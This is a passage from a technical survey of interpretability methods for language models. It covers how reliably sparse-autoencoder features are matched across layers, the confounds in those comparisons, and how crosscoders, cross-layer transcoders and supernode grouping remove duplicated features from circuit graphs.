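None of the adjacent-layer studies seems to have measured how often its matching method succeeds between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. This rate is a practical ceiling on the match rate between layers. If two such dictionaries share only 60% of their latents, a comparison between adjacent layers would leave 40% without a match even if the next block left the vectors unchanged.

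Suppose the same-layer rate is $r = 60\%$ and the rate between adjacent layers is $c = 45\%$. If a latent's chance of persisting is unrelated to its chance of reappearing in another run, then $c = rp$, where $p$ is the share of features that persist. This gives

$$p = \frac{c}{r} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

The raw comparison suggests that 55% of features changed, while the corrected one suggests 25%.

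The correction depends heavily on the assumption that a feature's persistence between layers is independent of how reliably training recovers it. For example, a simplified version of the two groups that Gerasimov and colleagues found might have 60 latents that would reappear in any training run and 40 that would reappear in none. Only the 60 can match between layers. If 45 of them do, the corrected estimate is 75%, which assumes that the features behind the other 40 persist equally often. The comparison cannot show whether they do, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45%, if none of those features persist, to 85%, if all of them do. If rare features are both harder to recover and shorter-lived, the true rate will be below 75%.

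The correction also requires the same criterion, width, sparsity and training for both rates. Otherwise $r$ could come from an easier test than $c$. Because $r$ can vary with depth, it should be measured at both layers. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap in the middle layers of Pythia-160M but less in the earlier layers and the last one. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of two widths for a model trained on molecules. The larger dictionary recovered more than 80% of the smaller one's latents with a cosine above 0.9 at layer 1, but only 55% to 65% in layers 3 to 5. The average cosine fell much less, from 0.94 to about 0.90. With a strict threshold, deeper layers could seem to change their features faster just because their dictionaries are less reproducible.

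The ceiling could change how we interpret the later layers of GPT-2 small, where about 20% of latents have a match with a correlation of at least 0.95. If two seeds at one layer shared 90% of their latents by this criterion, the corrected persistence would be about 22%, but if they shared only 25%, it would be 80%. We can't infer the ceiling from the high overlap reported for ReLU dictionaries, because two latents can easily have a decoder cosine above 0.7 and a correlation below 0.95.

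### Matches that come too easily

Training can also make persistence look too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so latent 500 at layer 7 probably started with the same weights as latent 500 at layer 8 if the two dictionaries have the same width. Because the residual streams of the two layers are similar, training could lead both latents to the same feature, even if different starting weights would have led to another one. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on these shared starting weights. The same concern applies to the other studies that match Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, including the one by Cho and colleagues that reported the figure of over 95%.

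The evidence that shared initial weights have a strong effect is mixed. If most latents had stayed close to those weights, pairing them by number would work well, but Balagansky and colleagues found that it worked badly. The particle-physics path also has a different number at every layer shown. But two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from independent weights, so those runs probably shared their initial weights, and some latents kept their numbers through training.

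Latent indices can be used to check whether shared initialization explains some of the matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries. If the latents of two dictionaries were paired one-to-one at random, an average of one pair would share an index, whatever the width. If hundreds of matched pairs between two layers share an index, the shared initialization probably helped produce them. A count close to one would make this explanation much less likely.

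Starting a layer's dictionary from the previous layer's trained dictionary can save compute, but it would create a stronger version of the same problem. Latents that already reconstruct the new layer fairly well would tend to change little during training, so many matches would exist from the start.

Loose matching criteria also inflate persistence. With 5 million training tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK latents in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had the same counterpart whether matched by encoder or by decoder, but only 2% also passed the cosine threshold of 0.7. In one ReLU pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was about medical topics and the other about mathematical expressions, code and lists. This pair would have counted as persistent if every agreed counterpart were accepted.

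Vague written explanations can hide such errors. In Paulo and Belrose's examples, the unrelated counterparts have explanations such as "Punctuation marks", which predicted activity about as well as guessing. A language model that compares only the wording can't detect how poorly an explanation predicts activity. Balagansky and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o mini, didn't accept everything, since it gave almost no "same" ratings in Gemma's early layers. But explanations at later layers may be more alike for reasons unrelated to the matches, so one would also need its ratings of random pairs from those layers for comparison.

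Even matches that pass strict tests may not reflect anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic explanations. Each block in an untrained transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the token's embedding remains part of the sum. Dictionaries at adjacent layers could therefore share many latents for single words. The match rate in such a model would show how much persistence comes from the architecture and the text alone.

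### Training dictionaries to agree

A more reproducible training method would raise the same-layer ceiling and shrink the correction. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual encoder with a procedure that searches separately for each vector's best sparse activations. This improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for their activations, compared with the average of six SAE methods.

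Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Some latents moved to less stable directions during this training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. They also list methods that tie latents to examples in the data, set target frequencies for groups of latents, or train on text the model generated.

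Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. Principal component analysis has no random start, so it gives essentially the same directions every time on the same data, but its directions rarely matched across different texts in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. For comparisons between layers, a training method must also make each layer's runs agree without tying the layers to each other. If every layer started from one common pool of latents, the shared start would itself make features seem to persist.

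### A set of controls

The following controls would separate most of these effects. Existing studies have used several of them, but apparently never together.

| Control | Error it would reveal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Match two seeds at each layer by the criterion used between layers | Unstable latents counted as changed features | Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues and Suvorikova and colleagues compared seeds, but only within a layer |
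| Compare layers with the same seed and with different seeds | Matches inherited from a common start | Apparently none; Balagansky and colleagues tested pairing by number |
| Keep width and training data fixed, and vary L0 at both layers | Breaks or matches caused by sparsity | Balagansky and colleagues tested five levels of sparsity between layers 20 and 21, and a set with similar L0 across layers |
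| Report random pairs and several thresholds | Matches that are no better than chance | Balcells and colleagues varied the threshold; Cho and colleagues used random pairs |
| Have the judge rate explanations for random pairs from the same layers | Matches based on vague wording | Apparently none; Cho and colleagues compared explanations for high- and low-scoring pairs |
| Repeat the comparison in a transformer with random weights | Persistence that requires no learning | Apparently none for adjacent layers |

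Four dictionaries are enough for the first two controls. One could train dictionaries on layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, using seeds 1 and 2 for each layer and keeping the width, data and training time the same. Comparing the two seeds within each layer gives two estimates of the ceiling. Of the four comparisons between layers, two pair dictionaries with the same seed and two pair dictionaries with different seeds. If the same-seed pairs match more often, the difference measures the effect of shared initialization, and the persistence estimate should use only the different-seed pairs. Four more dictionaries, trained on the same layers of a GPT-2 with random weights, would supply the untrained baseline.

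## Why repeated features make circuits hard to read

A circuit is a small causal graph that explains one behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one to explain how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In simplified form, it has two paths: the words "plays" and "sport" activate latents that favour the names of sports in general, and the player's name activates latents related to basketball. A graph like this is readable only if it has few nodes. When every layer has its own dictionary, a feature that lasts for 20 layers becomes 20 nodes and 19 copying links.

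### What duplication does to a circuit

Balcells and colleagues' graph for GPT-2 small has roughly 300,000 nodes and more than 6 billion possible links. They point out that latents passed from layer to layer in this graph take up dictionary entries without adding new information. A circuit for one prompt includes only active latents, but it can still be large. If 50 latents are active at each of the twelve layers, a single token has 600 nodes and 27,500 possible links between adjacent layers.

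*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Features A and B are present from layer 1 to layer 5. The MLPs at layers 3 and 4 combine them into feature C, which is present at layers 3, 4 and 5. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need 13 latents in total for these three features. Ten of the links between the latents would only copy a feature to the next layer, and four would represent the computation of C. The ideal graph has three nodes and two links, from A to C and from B to C.

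Copies also make it harder to measure how much a feature matters. Suppose a feature persists from layer 1 to layer 20, and blocks 6, 11 and 16 and the final output each use it to add 1 to the logit of the right answer. Removing the feature from the stream at one layer also removes all its later copies. The direct effect of a copy is the part of its effect that doesn't pass through a later copy.

| Copy removed | Fall in the logit | Direct effect |
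|---|---|---|
| Any from layers 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 at layer 5, otherwise 0 |
| Any from layers 6 to 10 | 3 | 1 at layer 10, otherwise 0 |
| Any from layers 11 to 15 | 2 | 1 at layer 15, otherwise 0 |
| Any from layers 16 to 20 | 1 | 1 at layer 20, otherwise 0 |

The 20 ablation effects add up to 50, although the feature adds only 4 to the logit. The direct effects add up to 4, but a researcher who drops every node with a direct effect below 1.5 would remove the feature entirely.

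Long chains are also fragile, because a single dictionary without a latent for the feature is enough to break them.

### Describing what the blocks write

Many of these copies exist only because the dictionaries describe the residual stream. Ge and colleagues instead described the token embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs that GPT-2 small adds to the stream. With this approach, a feature that one block writes appears once, and the stream links it directly to every later layer that reads it.

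For the MLPs they used transcoders, because an SAE on an MLP's output doesn't show how the MLP computed it. The MLP's own neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier latent on the output depends on whatever else is present. A transcoder replaces this computation by predicting the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)$$

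An earlier latent $j$ at the same token then adds $f_j\,(e_k \cdot d_j)$ to the input of transcoder latent $k$'s activation function. The weight $e_k \cdot d_j$ is the same for every text, apart from the rescaling of the residual stream.

This removes passive copies but not repeated writing. One latent that Ge and colleagues studied helps GPT-2 small predict the "M" in a second occurrence of "WebM". A latent from the layer 0 MLP, active on the first "M", supplies 35.0% of its activation. Seven others, from the layer 0 attention and the MLPs at layers 1 and 3, supply another 33.0% and respond to "M" or to single capital letters. A single node for "this token is M" might account for up to two-thirds of the activation, but the graph divides that share among eight nodes.

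Ameisen and colleagues found a longer chain with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, a pattern they call amplification.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids copies by giving a latent one activation for all the layers it covers. In the version by Lindsey and colleagues, the encoder adds up what it reads from every layer, and each latent $j$ has a decoder direction $d_j^{\,l}$ for each layer $l$:

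$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|x^{l} - \hat{x}^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x) \sum_l \|d_j^{\,l}\|$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors. A latent with an activation of 1 and unit vectors at 20 layers adds $20\lambda$ to the loss, as much as 20 separate latents would. This makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. If the penalty instead used the length of all the decoder vectors joined into one, the same latent would add $\sqrt{20}\,\lambda$, or about $4.5\lambda$, and training would favour latents that span many layers.

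Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. Its penalty doesn't favor latents that span layers, so the lower loss is good evidence that adjacent layers contain a lot of redundant information. The crosscoder also needed far fewer active latents to reach a given reconstruction error across the whole model.

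The crosscoder saves latents but takes more compute to train. Training a crosscoder with a given number of latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with that many latents each. For large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute of separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers didn't help, because performance fell steadily as the window got narrower.

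Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it, and many had substantial vectors at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted, even between layers where the vectors stayed long. In a separate experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream entering an MLP and on the MLP's output. Latents present in both often had quite different directions in each, which suggests that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction. A crosscoder can follow such a feature, but the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues has to use the same direction at every layer.

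A crosscoder cannot use a single latent to represent a feature that persists across layers on some tokens but not on others. Copy suppression in GPT-2 small may be an example, since it weakens the prediction of "love" at layer 10 only if the word has already occurred in the text. A latent with one activation for layers 9 to 11 would be wrong at layer 11 on tokens where this suppression occurs, unless another latent corrected it. Demou and colleagues found that most crosscoder latents depend on only one or two layers, so a single node can make a feature look more evenly shared across layers than the encoder's evidence supports.

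If a crosscoder's encoder reads all layers, a latent's activation at layer 2 can depend on the residual stream at layer 15, so the latent has no definite place in a circuit's causal order. Lindsey and colleagues tested a version in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. If a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature first read at layer 1, the graph can link the two directly. To perform as well as an ordinary crosscoder, this version needed a dictionary three to four times as large. They warn that the causal structure it shows probably differs from the model's.

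### One shared dictionary with a router

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, reduce the cost by using one ordinary TopK SAE for several layers and choosing a single layer for each token. Their router, a small matrix trained together with the SAE, turns the sum of the streams into a probability for each layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{\mathrm{router}} \sum_l x^{l}\Big), \qquad l^{*} = \arg\max_l\, p_l, \qquad x_{\mathrm{route}} = p_{l^{*}}\,x^{l^{*}}$$

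The SAE, called RouteSAE, encodes and reconstructs only $x_{\mathrm{route}}$. With 64 active latents, it produced 22.5% more interpretable latents than the single-layer baseline in the middle half of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and GPT-4o scored them 22.3% higher for interpretability.

Much of this gain may come from training on several layers. When Shi and colleagues replaced the router with random choices, the SAE sometimes produced a larger number of interpretable latents than RouteSAE, although their scores were lower. RouteSAE also did far better than a crosscoder, but Shi and colleagues wrote the crosscoder themselves without official code and say its results may not reflect what the method can do.

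RouteSAE produces no duplicate nodes for a token because it describes only one layer for each token. If the router chooses layer 8, the activations don't show whether the feature was already present at layer 6 or still present at layer 10, and the token has no latents at other layers to link it to. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't yet optimised for finding cross-layer features. RouteSAE is better suited to cataloguing and steering features than to tracing circuits.

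### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder combines the fixed links of a transcoder with a crosscoder's ability to write to many layers. Since each latent contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, Ameisen and colleagues write the prediction at layer $l$ as a sum over the layers up to $l$:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, f^{\,l'}(x^{l'})$$

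where $f^{\,l'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read layer $l'$. If seven MLPs in a row amplify the Copenhagen feature, one early latent can supply all seven contributions.

They use these latents to draw an attribution graph for each prompt. They first record which positions each attention head attends to and how much the model rescales the stream, then keep both fixed. They also add the transcoder's errors back as separate nodes, so that the outputs match the original model exactly. With everything else fixed, the effect of one latent on another is linear. For a latent $s$ at layer $l_s$ and a latent $t$ at layer $l_t$ on the same token, the part of the link that passes straight through the residual stream is

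$$f_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} d_s^{\,l} \cdot e_t$$

up to the fixed rescaling. The full link also includes paths through the attention heads. All that latent $s$ writes before layer $l_t$ goes into one number, which is how the copies disappear from the graph. Because the sum stops at the reader's layer, a latent can also erase its own earlier output. If it contributes 2 at layer 5 and −2 at layer 8, latents at layer 7 receive 2 and latents at layer 10 receive nothing.

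The links into a latent add up to its value before the activation function, apart from constant terms. But even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had a length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Each set had 10 million latents. In another pair of graphs, the share of influence on the output that could be traced back to the input words instead of to errors was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate ones.

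The reconstruction is still far from complete. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million latents, had 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced and no errors added back, its top prediction matched the original model's for half the tokens tested. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

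Holding attention patterns fixed also leaves some circuits almost empty. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to that name because it followed "Aunt".

Collapsing the layers doesn't remove all repetition, because a wide dictionary also splits features within a layer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

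### When a shortcut hides a real step

The main risk of removing repeated features from a graph is removing part of the mechanism too. In the Copenhagen example, the graph with separate transcoders shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so if it also happens in the model, the graph is missing part of the mechanism.

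*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a clear case in a toy model whose circuit is known. The model computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ from four inputs that are each 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

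One of the first two equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two equals 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer adds all four, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents at the second layer. According to the LessWrong post on this work, the transcoder had learned a lookup table of eight latents at the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and they write the second layer's output directly.

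Erasing the first XOR's result between the two layers reveals the difference. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the model's second layer then receives 1 instead of 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The transcoder's prediction stays at 1 because its latent has already written the answer.

The post traces the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\big(c\,\|D_j\|\,f_j\big)$$

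where $D_j$ is all of latent $j$'s decoder vectors joined into one and $c$ is a constant. A latent that writes a unit vector at each of two layers has $\|D_j\| = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents have lengths that add up to 2. The tanh function levels off for large values, which makes the extra output of a strongly active latent cheaper still. The loss has no term for getting the intermediate steps right.

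Changing the penalty may not be enough. One reader of the post informally tested a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths for each layer, as Lindsey and colleagues do, in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3. The spread of active latents across layers hardly changed.

The post also presents possible evidence of shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2 small, its cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers. Separate transcoders, otherwise trained the same way, had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from latents in layers 0 and 1, while in graphs from Gemma Scope's separate transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

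The post acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Even a faithful cross-layer transcoder should use more early latents, because a feature that many MLPs amplify needs only one latent at the layer where it first appears. The two Gemma transcoders also come from different teams, so their training may account for part of the difference. In the cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, most layers from 10 to 22 had more active latents than the average layer, so cross-layer transcoders don't always concentrate their active latents in the first two layers.

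The same post illustrates the risk with a case study of Gemma 2 2B, which can continue the MIT software licence from memory, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders had abstract latents that were active on varied prompts and could steer the model, but the cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart for them. A reader objected that this might be a single missing latent. According to a reply in the post, the loss encourages such omissions, and more case studies are under way.

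The post suggests distinguishing amplification from a real intermediate step by comparing the directions that adjacent layers write. According to the post, roughly perpendicular directions are unambiguous evidence of two steps. But Lindsey and colleagues found crosscoder features that persist while their direction changes rapidly, which makes this test less reliable. Removing the first layer's direction and checking whether the next layer's direction still appears would show whether the later layer depends on the earlier direction, but one would still have to check that the two directions represent different features.

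Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with interventions. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent in the model. They also changed latents in the model and in the linear version that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. A link between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than one that skips most of the model, although the long links keep these graphs short.

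Separate transcoders may also be unfaithful to the model, because they too are trained only to predict each MLP's output with few latents. But they can't predict a late MLP's output directly from an early layer, which rules out the toy model's shortcut. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, so researchers can compare a cross-layer graph with one from separate transcoders on the same prompt. Steps that appear only in the graph from separate transcoders are good candidates for an intervention.

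### Grouping the copies afterwards

Another option is to keep one dictionary per layer and merge similar nodes after building the graph. Ameisen and colleagues merge similar nodes by hand and call each group a supernode. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they merged three latents for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. They tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

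Cao and colleagues automated the grouping with the Wasserstein distance they use to match latents. Here they join each token's vectors from all layers into one, so that latents from anywhere in the model can be compared. They then look for groups $C$ with a small average distance between their members:

$$\min \sum_{C} \frac{1}{|C|\,(|C|-1)} \sum_{\substack{u, v \in C \\ u \ne v}} D(u,v)$$

To test the groups, they gave a language model half the latents in a supernode and asked it to describe what those latents had in common. They then mixed the other half with latents from other supernodes and asked the model to pick one that fitted the description. The table gives the percentage of correct choices over 200 circuits.

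| Grouping method | Gemma, 50 nodes into 5 | GPT-2, 50 nodes into 5 | Gemma, 200 nodes into 20 | GPT-2, 200 nodes into 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic transport | 60.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 73.7 |
| Decoder cosine | 51.9 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| Scaled decoder distance | 54.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Chosen by a language model | 58.2 | 65.4 | – | – |
| Attribution between latents | 50.3 | 63.9 | 52.7 | 65.4 |

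In GPT-2, whose dictionaries describe the residual stream, semantic transport was no better than decoder cosine on the smaller circuits and only about two points better on the larger ones. Its clearest advantage over decoder cosine was again in Gemma's MLP outputs. The language model method has no result for the larger circuits because they didn't fit into the model's context window.

The test measures whether the latents in a group have similar meanings, not whether they have similar roles in the circuit. Suppose block 6 uses a layer 5 latent to raise a logit by 2, and block 13 uses its layer 12 copy to lower the same logit by 2. The two copies could easily end up in one supernode, whose total effect would be zero. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping latents only if their effects on later nodes have the same sign.

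Merging latents can also hide the order in which they activate. If a Copenhagen latent activates a Denmark latent, which activates another Copenhagen latent, grouping them by meaning produces two supernodes that activate each other. This loop still shows the exchange between the two concepts, which a cross-layer transcoder would hide. The order can be recovered by expanding the supernodes, because the original graph still exists.
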